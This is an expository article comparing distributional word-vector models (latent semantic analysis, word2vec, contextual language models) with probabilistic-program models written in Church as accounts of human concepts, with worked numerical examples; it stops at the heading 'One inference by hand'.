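# Word vectors and probabilistic programs as accounts of human concepts

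## What a theory of concepts has to explain

Concepts are the mental representations that people use to classify things, draw conclusions about them and build thoughts. Someone who has the concept DOG can pick out a dog in the street, expect it to bark, and wonder whether dogs dream. (By convention, capitals mark a concept and quotation marks a word.) Philosophers and cognitive scientists mostly agree that concepts do these jobs, but they disagree about what form a concept takes. One account, which grew out of research on word meaning, treats a concept as a position in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Another, which grew out of research on reasoning, treats it as a piece of a computer program that includes random choices and can therefore describe an uncertain world.

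Either account has to explain how people routinely understand phrases they have never met. Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, give the example "apartment dog". Few people have heard the phrase, but most will take it to mean a dog that suits life in an apartment, probably a small and quiet one. They can also infer that a pug would be a better example than a sheepdog, and that a neighbour who has just bought "a real apartment dog" probably doesn't need it to guard a farm. People can reason in the same way about things that don't exist. *Meaning without reference in large language models* gives the example "aphid-sized accordion", which people know human fingers could not play, even though they have never seen one.

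### Typicality, combination, inference and learning

The pug and the sheepdog illustrate *typicality*, which is how good an example of a category people judge something to be. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. These judgments predict other behaviour. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), people agree more quickly that an apple is a fruit than that a plum is. Categories also have vague boundaries. In *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, a review of decades of his own experiments, Hampton (2024) reports that people disagree about borderline cases and often change their own answers when asked again. They will also say that a child's car seat is a chair and that a chair is furniture, but deny that the car seat is furniture. If categories were strictly nested, the car seat would have to be furniture. The answers make more sense if people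 are judging similarity, since a car seat resembles a chair in some respects and a chair resembles other furniture in different ones.

A theory of concepts also has to explain how concepts combine. *Compositionality* means that the meaning of a complex expression or thought depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together, which is why "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" differ although the words are the same. *Systematicity* means that anyone who can think one of those thoughts can also think the other. *Productivity* is the capacity to form and understand indefinitely many new thoughts from a limited stock of concepts. People do not combine concepts quite as logic would, although these three properties make concepts look like the symbols of logic. In Hampton's study, 54% of participants agreed that a lift is a vehicle, but 82% of a separate group agreed that it is a machine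 that is also a vehicle. Anything that is both a machine and a vehicle is a vehicle, so on a strictly logical reading the second figure should not exceed the first.

People also draw conclusions from very little evidence. *Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*, by Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg, illustrates this with tug-of-war. If Tom beats Nick one-on-one, that is some evidence that Tom is strong. If Nick then beats three other people, Tom starts to look strong compared with people in general, though he has played only once. If Nick was not trying against Tom but did try in the later matches, confidence in Tom's strength drops again. The same reasoning applies to teams of any size, new players, and other contests such as doubles ping-pong or a maths competition.

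Finally, a theory of concepts has to explain how people learn so much from so little evidence, and why some categories are easier to learn than others. A child who calls a goat a cow may hear "No, that's not a cow, it's a goat", and begin to notice the smaller body, the longer head and perhaps the beard. In 1968 Michael Posner and Steven Keele made categories of dot patterns, each by distorting a central pattern that the learners never saw. When the central patterns were different enough from one another, people learned the categories without much trouble and could then classify the unseen central patterns too. By contrast, Hampton notes, people have great difficulty finding a rule such as "has at least two of these three features".

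Typicality and vagueness suggest that concepts are graded, while systematic combination suggests that they have parts and rules. *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, by Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, adds to the list of things to explain: definitions, relations between things, knowledge of procedures, and categories that people invent on the spot, such as things to take from a house on fire. It is easy to find a format that handles one item on the list well, but difficult to find one that handles them all.

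### Words and concepts

A word's meaning and the concept it expresses are so closely related that psychologists often treat learning one as learning the other, but they are not the same. Lake and Murphy describe a word's meaning as a pointer into a person's knowledge of the world. In their example, Marjorie tells Todd that she can't come to a reception "because of Fred", and when he looks puzzled, she adds that Fred is her dog. Todd knows that dogs need food and walks and don't like being alone, so he can work out the explanation himself. The word "dog" gave him access to that knowledge, though Marjorie mentioned none of it.

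In *Concepts*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the philosopher Shea (2024) also distinguishes the concept, meaning the representation that stands for dogs, from the information a person stores with it. Two people may both have the concept even if one knows far more about dogs. There also seem to be concepts without words. Some birds that hide food remember where they put each item, how quickly it will spoil and whether another bird was watching, and they choose which items to recover accordingly. Many philosophers take this as evidence that animals without language have concepts, though others agree that the birds have representations but deny that these are concepts.

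The distinction matters because one account began with words and the other with reasoning. Researchers first used vectors to study what a word's use in text reveals about its meaning, and only later did psychologists propose them as a theory of what is in people's heads. Researchers working on probabilistic programs started by modeling reasoning and then had to add a mapping from sentences to thoughts. A model that predicts how people use a word therefore does not necessarily explain the concept behind it, and a good model of reasoning may not explain how words get their meanings.

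### Definitions, prototypes, examples and theories

Both accounts face problems that older ones faced. For a long time the standard view was that a concept is a definition, a set of conditions that every member must meet and that together are enough for membership. The stock example is BACHELOR, defined as an unmarried man, and legal concepts are deliberately defined this way. In 1956 Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin based an experiment on this idea. They showed students an array of 81 figures, told them that one of these belonged to a class, and let them ask about others until they had worked out the rule. Rules that joined features with "and" tended to be the easiest. But people have rarely found such rules for everyday concepts. When Hampton interviewed people in depth about eight common categories, only half proved to have defining features, and people could not say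 which features those were. Definitions also don't explain why people find some members of a category more typical than others. Typicality doesn't refute definitions, though, because people rate some even numbers as better examples than others even though "even number" has a definition.

Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis proposed in the 1970s that a category instead has a *prototype*, a summary of the features its members tend to have. Something belongs to the category if it is similar enough to the prototype, and it is more typical the more similar it is. This explains why robins and penguins are both birds but robins are more typical. The theory explains considered judgments less well. When told about a dog that surgeons have altered to look like a raccoon, most adults and even children say that it is still a dog. The theory also has trouble with combined concepts, because the typical pet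 fish is brightly coloured but the typical pet and the typical fish are not.

The *exemplar* theory is closely related to the prototype theory, but on this view people store particular examples instead of a summary. They might store a metal spoon and a wooden one, and compare new objects with those. The *theory theory* departs more radically from the prototype theory. On this view, a concept gets its content from its place in an informal theory of some domain, much as "mass" gets its content from physics. For example, people think that something hidden inside an animal makes it a dog and causes its appearance, so they think it would still be a dog after surgery on its outside. But no two people hold exactly the same theory of dogs, which makes it hard to explain how they can share the concept DOG.

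Shea reports that researchers gradually came to accept that prototypes, examples and theories all play a part in classification and inference, with different ones used on different occasions. The philosopher Edouard Machery went further in 2009, arguing that if such different structures are involved, psychologists should stop talking about "concepts" altogether, but most have not done so.

### Distance, probability and levels of explanation

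The newer accounts differ from the older ones mainly in their mathematics, and it takes very little of it to follow the argument. A *vector* is an ordered list of numbers. It fixes a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and the distance between two points a and b is

$$\text{distance}(a,b)=\sqrt{(a_1-b_1)^2+(a_2-b_2)^2+\dots}$$

In 1973 Lance Rips, Edward Shoben and Edward Smith used such a space for mammals. People rated how similar pairs of animals were, and a scaling procedure placed similar animals close together. The two main dimensions appeared to be size and predatoriness. For example, with invented coordinates, a wolf might be at (5, 9), a lion at (8, 9) and a mouse at (1, 1), which puts the wolf 3 units from the lion and about 9 from the mouse. In the study, the distance between an animal and the name of its category predicted how long people took to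 judge sentences such as "All bears are mammals", and this distance can serve as a measure of typicality.

A *probability distribution* assigns each possibility a number between zero and one, with all the numbers adding up to one. On the Bayesian reading these numbers are degrees of belief, and Bayes' rule gives the way to revise them:

$$P(h\mid d)=\frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P(d\mid h')\,P(h')}$$

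Here h is a hypothesis and d is the data. P(h) is the *prior*, the degree of belief in h before seeing the data. P(d | h) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the data if h were true. P(h | d) is the *posterior*, the degree of belief in h after seeing the data. It is proportional to how plausible h already was multiplied by how well h predicts the data. The denominator adds up the product of prior and likelihood for every hypothesis under consideration, so that the posteriors total one.

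The entry on Bayesian models in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of someone who sees grey clouds on a summer's day. Suppose, for illustration, that the priors are 0.70 for a sunny day, 0.29 for rain and 0.01 for a forest fire nearby, and that the probability of such clouds is 0.1 on a sunny day and 0.8 in the other two cases. Multiplying each prior by the corresponding probability of clouds gives 0.070, 0.232 and 0.008. Dividing these by their sum, 0.310, gives about 0.23 for sun, 0.75 for rain and 0.03 for fire. Fire explains the clouds as well as rain does, but it is much less probable because its prior is so low.

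In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system such as the mind. The *computational level* describes the problem the system solves and the ideal solution. The *algorithmic level* describes the representations and steps the system uses to solve it. The *implementation level* describes the physical machinery, such as neurons. Bayes' rule as a model of thought normally belongs at the computational level, and using it this way does not imply that people looking out of the window do the division above. Whether the accounts of concepts address the same level is disputed.

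### Two lines of descent

The vector account has roots in linguistics and in psychology. In 1954 the American linguist Zellig Harris argued that one could tell from patterns of use alone that "oculist" is closer in meaning to "eye-doctor" than to "lawyer", because "oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in nearly the same surroundings. Linguists now use the term *distributional hypothesis* for the general idea that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. In 1957 the British linguist J. R. Firth supplied the slogan "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep*, show that Harris and Firth held very different views, though textbooks pair them. Harris wanted to study linguistic form without reference to anything outside language, while Firth's "company" included the people, objects and social situation around an utterance.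 Brunila and LaViolette also found that most of the 1990s papers that first built word vectors by computer cited neither man, so the line of descent is partly a construction by later authors.

The idea of a space came from psychology. Also in 1957, Charles Osgood and his colleagues published a method in which people rated a word such as "dictator" on scales like kind–cruel. The ratings could often be reduced to three dimensions, which were good or bad, strong or weak, and tense or relaxed. Osgood's group admitted that these leave out most of what a word means; someone could know all three values exactly without knowing whether the word was a noun or a verb. Roger Shepard then developed ways of recovering a space from similarity judgments alone. His technique uses people's ratings of how alike pairs of colours are to arrange the colours in a circle, the colour wheel, even though nobody mentioned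 a circle to the raters. *Distributional Semantics* (Boleda, 2026) describes the remaining step as a method for computing such spaces from large bodies of text, which arrived with digital corpora and faster machines.

The other line of thought comes from logic. George Boole's *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought* (1854) treated reasoning as algebra over symbols. In 1975 the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the idea its modern form, the *language of thought* hypothesis, which holds that thinking operates on structured, sentence-like mental representations. If Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, her beliefs contain the symbols DAVE, CATHY, BEN and TALLER in a certain arrangement, and that arrangement leads her to conclude that Dave is taller than Ben. This view explains productivity with almost no further assumptions, and Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn later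 used systematicity as an argument against neural-network models of the mind. Symbolic models were weak at handling uncertainty, because they determined whether a conclusion follows, which is little help with Tom and Nick.

Probability became part of this tradition late, after a false start. Psychologists in the 1960s found that people roughly followed Bayes' rule but were too slow to change their minds. Then in 1972 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people often ignore priors when they estimate probabilities, and enthusiasm faded. Shepard revived the approach in 1987 by using Bayes' rule to work out how likely an object is to share a property with a similar object. John Anderson extended the method to memory and categorisation in 1990. In the following decades researchers began to use logical rules, causal diagrams and grammars as the hypotheses in Bayes' rule, so a learner could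 have degrees of belief in the structured symbols Fodor wanted. Goodman and colleagues turned this into a general proposal about concepts, the *probabilistic language of thought*, in which concepts combine like expressions in a language and encode probability distributions.

Researchers disagree about whether word vectors or probabilistic programs describe the concepts people have. Defenders of vectors hold that a concept is a point in a high-dimensional space, and that its meaning comes from its relations to other points and from the computations that use it. Defenders of the probabilistic language of thought hold that a concept is a function that makes random choices, and that people combine these functions and use them to infer what is likely given the evidence.

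## Word meaning as a position in a space learned from text

In 2008 the linguist Alessandro Lenci described a weak and a strong version of the distributional hypothesis. In the weak version, a word's meaning affects where people use it, so its contexts are good evidence of what it means. In the strong version, the contexts also determine the meaning, and people learn much of what a word means from the pattern of its use. Psychologists who treat word vectors as a theory of the mind need something like the strong version. They have mostly argued for it by building a model that learns only from text and then testing what it has learned.

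### Counting, reweighting and compressing

The learner starts by counting. Its designer decides what will serve as a context, such as a neighbouring word or a whole paragraph, and the program records how often each word occurs in each context. Suppose a tiny body of text gives these counts for three words beside three others:

| | feeds | fur | drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| dog | 4 | 2 | 2 |
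| car | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Each row is a vector. The usual measure of how close two rows are is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2+\dots}{\sqrt{a_1^2+a_2^2+\dots}\;\sqrt{b_1^2+b_2^2+\dots}}$$

Because the cosine is divided by the lengths of the vectors, a rare word and a common one can still get a cosine of 1 if they appear in the same contexts in the same proportions. Words that share no contexts get 0. For cat and dog, the numerator is 16 + 8 + 0 = 24, and dividing by √32 × √24 gives 0.87. For dog and car, the cosine is 0.41.

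That is a lot of similarity for a dog and a car. It comes entirely from "drives", the most common context in the table. In real text, words like "the" cause the same trouble on a much larger scale. "Dog" occurs with "the" more often than with "bark", as Günther, Rinaldi and Marelli (2019) note in *Vector-space models of semantic representation from a cognitive perspective*, but "bark" is far more informative about dogs. The remedy is to compare how often a word and a context occur together with how often they would do so by chance. *Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) is the logarithm of that ratio:

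$$\text{PMI}(w,c)=\log_2\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}=\log_2\frac{\#(w,c)\cdot|D|}{\#(w)\cdot\#(c)}$$

Here # stands for a count and |D| for the total number of observations, which is 24 in the table. By chance, "cat" and "fur" would occur together 8 × 6 / 24 = 2 times. They occur together 4 times, so the ratio is 2 and the PMI is 1. "Dog" and "drives" occur together twice, compared with 3.3 times expected by chance, so their PMI is −0.74. *Positive* PMI replaces every negative value with zero, including the minus infinity that comes from a count of zero. Levy and Goldberg explain the intuition for this step in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* by observing that people easily think of things that go with Canada, such as snow, but find it much harder to think of things that don't.

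After reweighting, the rows are (0.58, 1, 0) for cat, (0.58, 0, 0) for dog and (0, 0, 1.26) for car. The cosine of dog and car drops to 0. The cosine of cat and dog also drops, to about 0.50, because "dog" occurs with "fur" exactly as often as chance predicts, which leaves feeding as the only context with a positive weight for both animals.

A real table has tens of thousands of columns, most of them nearly empty. *Singular value decomposition* rewrites such a table in terms of new dimensions, ordered by how much each contributes to reconstructing the original. Keeping only the strongest few hundred gives the best approximation possible with that many dimensions. In the example, the three new dimensions have strengths of 1.26, 1.20 and 0.49. Dropping the weakest leaves car at (1.26, 0), cat at (0, 1.15) and dog at (0, 0.36), so cat and dog point in exactly the same direction and their cosine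 is 1. This is too crude for a table of three words, since the difference in fur has disappeared, but it shows how compression moves words with partly similar rows together.

Discarding information can improve estimates, as Landauer and Dumais (1997) illustrate in *A Solution to Plato's Problem* with an example about three houses. From a hill, Jack estimates that house A is 5 units from both B and C, and that B and C are 8 apart. Jill draws a triangle from his figures. Jack then mentions that all three houses are on one straight road. The longest distance must therefore equal the sum of the other two, so Jill corrects the estimates to 4.5, 4.5 and 9. Knowing the right number of dimensions lets her use each estimate to improve the others. Landauer and Dumais conjectured that the same applies to words. Text gives poor estimates of how similar two words are, because most pairs never occur together.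 Even synonyms such as "overweight" and "corpulent" may not, since people tend to use one or the other. Fitting all the estimates into one space with the right number of dimensions might fill in the gaps.

### An encyclopedia and a vocabulary test

Landauer and Dumais called their method *latent semantic analysis* and tried it on 4.6 million words from an encyclopedia for young students. They took up to 2,000 characters from each of 30,473 articles and counted how often each of 60,768 words occurred in each sample. They weighted each count by taking its logarithm and dividing by a measure of how evenly the word was spread over the samples, which has much the same effect as PMI. Then they compressed the table of weighted counts to about 300 dimensions. The program had no dictionary or grammar, and it ignored the order of words within a sample.

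They tested the program on 80 synonym questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language, each asking which of four words is closest in meaning to a given word. The program chose the option with the highest cosine and got 64.4% right. Applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5% on the same questions. The program's errors also somewhat resembled theirs, as the cosines of the incorrect options correlated at 0.44 with how often students picked them.

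The program's score depended heavily on the number of dimensions. Corrected for guessing, its 64.4% becomes 52.5%. With the same correction, it scored 16% with no compression and 13% with only two or three dimensions, the number Osgood had worked with. Landauer and Dumais found the best number of dimensions by looking at the test scores, which favours the program a little, but scores stayed between 45% and 53% over a fairly broad range around 300.

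The simulation also provided an answer to a puzzle about how children learn words. American pupils in late primary and early secondary school add 10 to 15 words a day to the vocabulary they can recognise on a test. Most of these must come from reading, because schools teach few words directly and children of that age already know almost all the words they hear in speech. But they read only about 50 paragraphs a day, and when researchers test children on the words in a text before and after reading it, about one word for every 20 paragraphs goes from wrong to right. That accounts for only 2.5 words a day, so children seem to also learn words from paragraphs that don't contain them.

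To find out whether the program did the same, Landauer and Dumais swapped some occurrences of the test words for nonsense words, which let them control how many samples contained each one, and they also varied the total amount of text. Performance on a word improved when the program met it more often. It also improved when the program read more text in which the word never appeared. They fitted the results with the formula

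$$z=0.128\,\log_{10}(0.076\,T)\,\log_{10}(31.9\,S)$$

where T is the number of samples read, S is the number that contain the word, and z measures how far the right answer stands out from the wrong ones. For a word met twice in 25,000 samples, z is 0.758. Meeting it once more raises z to 0.832. Reading one more paragraph without it raises z by only about 0.00001, but the vocabulary holds more than 11,000 words of that frequency, and together their tiny gains add about 0.08 to the number of words the reader would get right. Over the whole vocabulary, the estimate came to 0.05 words per paragraph from the words in the paragraph and 0.15 from all the others. At 50 paragraphs a day that makes 10 words, three quarters of them learned indirectly.

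Landauer and Dumais's estimate extrapolates far from 80 test items and rests on guesses about how much children read. The synonym score is solid evidence that text holds enough information to answer such questions, but not that children extract it the way the program did. Landauer and Dumais thought their estimate was, if anything, too low, since children can also use grammar, speech and what they see. They concluded that people can learn which words are similar in meaning without innate knowledge specific to language.

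### Predicting instead of counting

Latent semantic analysis processes the whole table at once. The *skip-gram* model, better known by the name of its software, word2vec, builds no table and reads through a text one word at a time. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) improved it in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*. For each neighbour a word has in the text, the program draws k words at random, then adjusts its vectors slightly to raise the score of the real pair and lower the scores of the random pairs.

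Each word has a vector w, and each word in its role as context has another vector c. The score is their dot product, w·c, the sum on top of the cosine formula. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns it into a probability that the pair came from the text. For one observed pair, training maximises

$$\log\sigma(w\cdot c)+k\cdot\mathbb{E}_{c_N}\big[\log\sigma(-w\cdot c_N)\big]$$

where c_N is a randomly drawn context and the 𝔼 takes the average over such draws.

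In 2014 Levy and Goldberg worked out what this amounts to. If x is the score of a particular pair, adding up the objective over the whole text gives

$$\#(w,c)\,\log\sigma(x)+k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\log\sigma(-x)$$

Real occurrences of the pair push x up, and random draws push it down in proportion to how often chance would bring the two together. The pushes balance when

$$w\cdot c=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\cdot|D|}{\#(w)\cdot\#(c)}-\log k=\text{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

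So the ideal word2vec vectors factorise the table of PMI values, shifted by a constant. With k = 1, the ideal score for "cat" and "fur" in the small example is ln 2, or 0.69, which is the earlier PMI of 1 converted from base-2 to natural logarithms.

The result holds exactly only if the vectors are long enough to reproduce every cell of the table. Shorter vectors only approximate it. In that case word2vec gives more weight to frequent pairs than to rare ones, while singular value decomposition weights all cells equally, so the two methods produce somewhat different spaces. On English Wikipedia with k = 1, Levy and Goldberg found that word2vec fell 31% short of the best possible value of its objective with 100 dimensions and 7% short with 1,000. Compressing a positive PMI table did at least as well as word2vec at predicting which words people find similar, but word2vec did better at completing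 analogies.

### Taxonomies from co-occurrence

Because the vectors come from a table of associations, theorists can predict the shape of the space from the statistics of the text. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, did this for relations such as "an owl is a bird". They took the relations from WordNet, a database that links each English noun to more general ones. In WordNet, "tree" and "plant" are one step apart, "bird" and "fish" two, and "bird" and "tree" four. How often two words occur together, relative to chance, falls off on average roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them.

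Nava and Wyart proved that if the association between two words depends only on the number of steps between them in a hierarchy, and shrinks as that number grows, the main dimensions of the space sort the words from coarse to fine. For example, a small hierarchy might have "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. The strongest dimension gives all seven words the same sign. The next separates plants from animals, and the two after that separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. With the curve that Nava and Wyart fitted to their data, the plant–animal dimension has a strength of about 2.7, compared with 1.8 for each of the finer ones. It is stronger because three words on each side reinforce one another, whereas the contrast between birds and fish has only one word on each side.

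Nava and Wyart then drew thousands of 15-word family trees from WordNet and compared the predicted dimensions with those of real word2vec vectors. The match was well above what they got by shuffling the words, and not only for organisms. It also held for the fixed vectors that Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, uses to score each word as a possible next word. Other researchers had found a related pattern in language models, in which the vector for a narrower category is roughly that of the broader one plus a component at right angles to it. They explained this arrangement by its usefulness. Nava and Wyart reproduced the pattern with vectors built from the fitted curve alone, so it is not evidence that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

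This is a strong result for the distributional account, since the "is a" relation looks like something only explicit rules could supply. But the proof assumes that association follows the taxonomy exactly, while in real text it does so only on average. A space arranged by branches also does not by itself contain the fact that every bird is an animal but not every animal is a bird. Cosine similarity is symmetrical, so a model needs an asymmetrical comparison to recover which of two words is more general. Günther and colleagues cite work that does this with ordinary word vectors. Nava and Wyart also left out words with more than one meaning, which cause trouble for any method that gives each word a single vector.

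### Words with several senses

The encyclopedia contained few baseball reports. In the space Landauer and Dumais built from it, "fly" has a cosine of 0.69 with "insect" and 0.53 with "airplane", but only 0.02 with "ball". Someone who reads that a player caught a high fly to left field needs the baseball sense, which the vector for "fly" hardly contains.

Landauer and Dumais pointed out that the rest of the sentence can make up for some of this. The average of the vectors of all the words in the baseball sentence has a cosine of 0.37 with "ball" and 0.17 with "insect". They also tested averaging on passages from an experiment in which the same ambiguous word ends two different stories. For example, a gardener with a hose hopes that water will deal with a mole, while a doctor hints at a serious reason for removing one. The average of the words before the ambiguous one was closer to a word related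 to the right sense ("ground" or "face") than to one related to the wrong sense in 37 of 56 passages, where chance would give 28. So the context carries usable information about the sense, but a plain average makes only modest use of it and ignores word order.

A *language model* is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text, and it handles context far more thoroughly. It begins much as word2vec would, by looking up a stored vector for each word or fragment of a word, and it also takes in each word's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer every word's vector receives a weighted mixture of information from the words around it. Leaving out a scaling factor, the update for word i is

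$$x_i\leftarrow x_i+\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\,V x_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m}}$$

The model computes a "query" vector q and a "key" vector k from each word. The better the query of word i matches the key of word j, the more word j contributes to the new vector for word i. The matrix V determines what each word contributes. A second step in each layer transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model scores the final vector against an output vector for every item in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for what comes next. Training adjusts the stored vectors and all the matrices together to make the text that actually follows more probable.

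Suppose one dimension stands for flying things and another for sport, and that "fly" starts at (3, 0), "player" at (0, 4) and "caught" at (1, 3). If the weights for "fly" are 0.6 on "player" and 0.4 on "caught", and V leaves vectors unchanged, the mixture is (0.4, 3.6). Adding it to the starting vector moves "fly" to (3.4, 3.6), so one layer raises its cosine with the sport dimension from 0 to 0.73. In a sentence about a jar of jam, the same starting vector would move in a different direction.

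The two kinds of vector are usually called *static* and *contextual*, as in *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024). With contextual vectors, "fly" has a starting point and then a new position in each use, so the model doesn't need a list of senses to choose from. Uses in baseball reports can cluster together, far from uses about insects, and positions can also reflect finer differences in meaning. Günther and colleagues mention the newspaper that someone reads, perhaps online, and the newspaper that someone holds over their head in the rain. A dictionary might give these one entry, although only the second has to be made of paper.

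Contextual vectors make the distributional account more powerful, but they make it harder to say which vector is the concept. Much of the model's information about flies is in matrices that it uses for every word, and the starting vector means little without them. Defenders of vectors can accept this, since they already trace part of a concept's meaning to the computations that use it, but it makes the account less like the simple picture of a word as a point.

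### What the account claims about minds

Günther and colleagues went through the 1,000 most cited articles that cite Landauer and Dumais and collected psychologists' misdescriptions of the theory. A common one is that it equates similarity of meaning with occurring together, when in fact the theory compares whole rows of the table. In their example, "physician" and "doctor" never occur together, but both occur with "patient", "hospital" and "medicine" in nearly the same proportions, and their cosine is 0.995. They compare this to two bus drivers on the same route, whom a passenger never sees together but comes to think of in much the same way.

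Another objection is that people could not learn this way, because they would have to store a lifetime of counts and then do an enormous calculation. Landauer and Dumais never claimed that people do this. They placed their model at Marr's computational level and compared it to the use of Fourier analysis for hearing, where a researcher can hold that the nervous system is sensitive to frequencies without supposing that it runs a computer's algorithm. Word2vec also partly explains the steps of learning, because it learns gradually and because, according to proofs cited by Günther and colleagues, models of its kind are mathematically equivalent to the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard theory of how animals learn that one thing predicts another. On this view, learning words from text is one case of a general ability to learn which things occur together more often than chance.

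Günther and colleagues defend the models against psychologists who regard them as engineering tools with no bearing on the mind, or as black boxes whose dimensions mean nothing. They argue that a theory is psychological because of what it is meant to explain, and that experiments must decide whether it is a good one. They concede that a single dimension of a word2vec vector usually has no meaning by itself, but researchers have recovered concreteness and Osgood's dimensions from such spaces by finding the directions along which words vary most. The models can also handle new words. One model learns from pairs such as "person" and "personify" how adding "-ify" changes a word's vector, and can then place "twitterify" in the space even if the word was not in its training text.

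Critics also object that people learn from the world and not just from text. Günther and colleagues reply that, in the theory, a context can be anything that regularly accompanies a word, including a scene or a sound, and that researchers use text because there is so much of it. Landauer and Dumais had already suggested adding pictures of rabbits as extra columns in their table. Models that combine text with features taken from images predict people's similarity ratings better than models that use text alone.

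Günther and colleagues leave several problems open. No single model does well on every task. Word vectors are good at synonym tests and similarity ratings but weaker at predicting which word comes to mind when people hear another. The models also learn passively from whatever text they are given, whereas children ask questions, point at things and find out whether others have understood them. And a theory that builds meaning from thousands of encounters has difficulty explaining how a child learns a new word from hearing it once.

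## Concepts as functions in a probabilistic program

A person needs to know something about how people win and lose matches to work out that a win counts for less if the loser wasn't trying. Goodman and colleagues start from this kind of knowledge. In their view, prototypes and stored examples explain how a concept supports predictions, while definitions and informal theories explain how concepts combine into larger thoughts. Informally, their probabilistic language of thought hypothesis is that one kind of representation supports both prediction and combination, so people can apply their concepts to new situations and still make sensible guesses.

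As they admit, this is more a list of requirements than a theory, since it isn't obvious that any single system could meet them all. In the formal version, they propose a system that does: "Concepts are stochastic functions." A function takes an input and returns an output. A *stochastic* function makes random choices along the way, so the same input can lead to different outputs. On this view, part of having the concept STRENGTH is having a function that takes a person and returns a strength, with some strengths more likely than others.

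Functions suit the purpose because the parts of a computation still combine in the same way when one step is random. If a step becomes a coin flip, the calculation defines a probability distribution over results. Logicians already had a very general system for building and applying functions, the λ-calculus, which can express anything a computer can calculate. Adding a random choice to it gives the *stochastic λ-calculus*. According to *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, by Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, this system can represent every probability distribution a computer can calculate. Because the system is so general, the format alone rules out very little, and the testable claims come from the particular functions a theorist writes down.

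### Flipping, remembering and conditioning

Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues (2012) turned the stochastic λ-calculus into a programming language called Church. Every operation goes inside parentheses with the operator first, so `(+ 1 2)` means 1 + 2. The basic random choice is `flip`, a weighted coin. `(flip 0.1)` returns true one time in ten, and `(and (flip 0.5) (flip 0.5))` returns true a quarter of the time. Running the combined function combines the probabilities, so no separate rule is needed.

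Here is a function for eye color:

```
(define eyecolor
  (lambda (x) (if (flip) 'blue 'brown)))
```

`lambda` creates a function, here with one input called x, and `(flip)` without a number is a fair coin flip. The quotation mark in `'blue` marks a *symbol*, a label that is equal only to itself. Symbols can also stand for people, so `(eyecolor 'bob)` returns a color for Bob, but a second call may return a different one. The operator `mem` turns a function into one that makes its random choices once for each input and afterwards returns the stored answer, so Bob's eye color stays the same and Alice's is chosen separately.

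Storing a function's results only saves time in ordinary programming, but in Church it changes what a program means. Two separate fair flips agree half the time, whereas a flip stored with `mem` returns the same value on every call. Church also has a version of `mem` that randomly reuses an old value or draws a new one on each call. A theorist can use it to sort objects into kinds without fixing the number of kinds in advance, since each new object either joins an existing kind or starts another.

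Reasoning enters through `query`, which has a list of definitions, a question and a condition:

```
(query
  (define a (flip))
  (define b (flip))
  a
  (or a b))
```

This query computes the probability that the first coin came up heads, given that at least one of the two did. One way to estimate it is to run the definitions many times and discard every run in which the condition is false. This removes the runs with two tails. The other three outcomes are equally common, and the first coin is heads in two of them, so the answer is 2/3. This method, called *rejection sampling*, is a form of Bayes' rule. Each hypothesis is sampled with probability equal to its prior and kept with probability equal to its likelihood, so its expected share of the kept runs is its posterior probability.

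In a second version of `eyecolor`, a person's eye color is random with probability 0.1, and otherwise copies the mother's or the father's with equal probability. The function computes a child's eye color from the parents', but a query can also infer a parent's from the child's. If Bob's parents are unrelated, learning that he has blue eyes raises the probability that his mother does from 0.5 to 0.725.

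Rejection sampling defines the right answer, but it is too slow for complicated evidence because almost every run would fail to match that evidence. Practical systems therefore use faster methods that approximate the same distribution. Goodman and colleagues aim to describe what people know and what conclusions that knowledge supports, and they leave open how people reach those conclusions.

### Four concepts for table tennis

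The best-known example is a small theory of table tennis. It needs four functions, and the first two are one line each:

```
(define strength
  (mem (lambda (person) (gaussian 10 3))))
(define lazy
  (mem (lambda (person game) (flip 0.1))))
```

The first function, `strength`, draws each player's strength from a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. It depends only on the person, so a player's strength stays the same all tournament. The second, `lazy`, gives each player a one in ten chance of being lazy in each game. It depends on both the person and the game, so someone can slack in one match and try in the next. The third adds up the strengths of a team's members, counting half for anyone who is lazy in that game. The fourth returns the team with the greater total as the winner.

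These functions don't refer to particular players or limit the size of a team, so the same definitions apply to any tournament, and only the question and the condition change. Earlier probabilistic models of reasoning often used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with a fixed set of variables, such as one for Bob's strength and one for Mary's. Adding a player to such a network requires a new diagram, but in Church it only requires a new symbol. If Bob and Mary beat two other people, the estimate of Bob's strength rises from 10 to about 11. If Bob, Mary and Alice beat a team of six, it rises to about 13. The condition can also include other kinds of evidence, such as Jane being more than twice as strong as Mary, which can be written using `strength` and ordinary arithmetic.

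### One inference by hand

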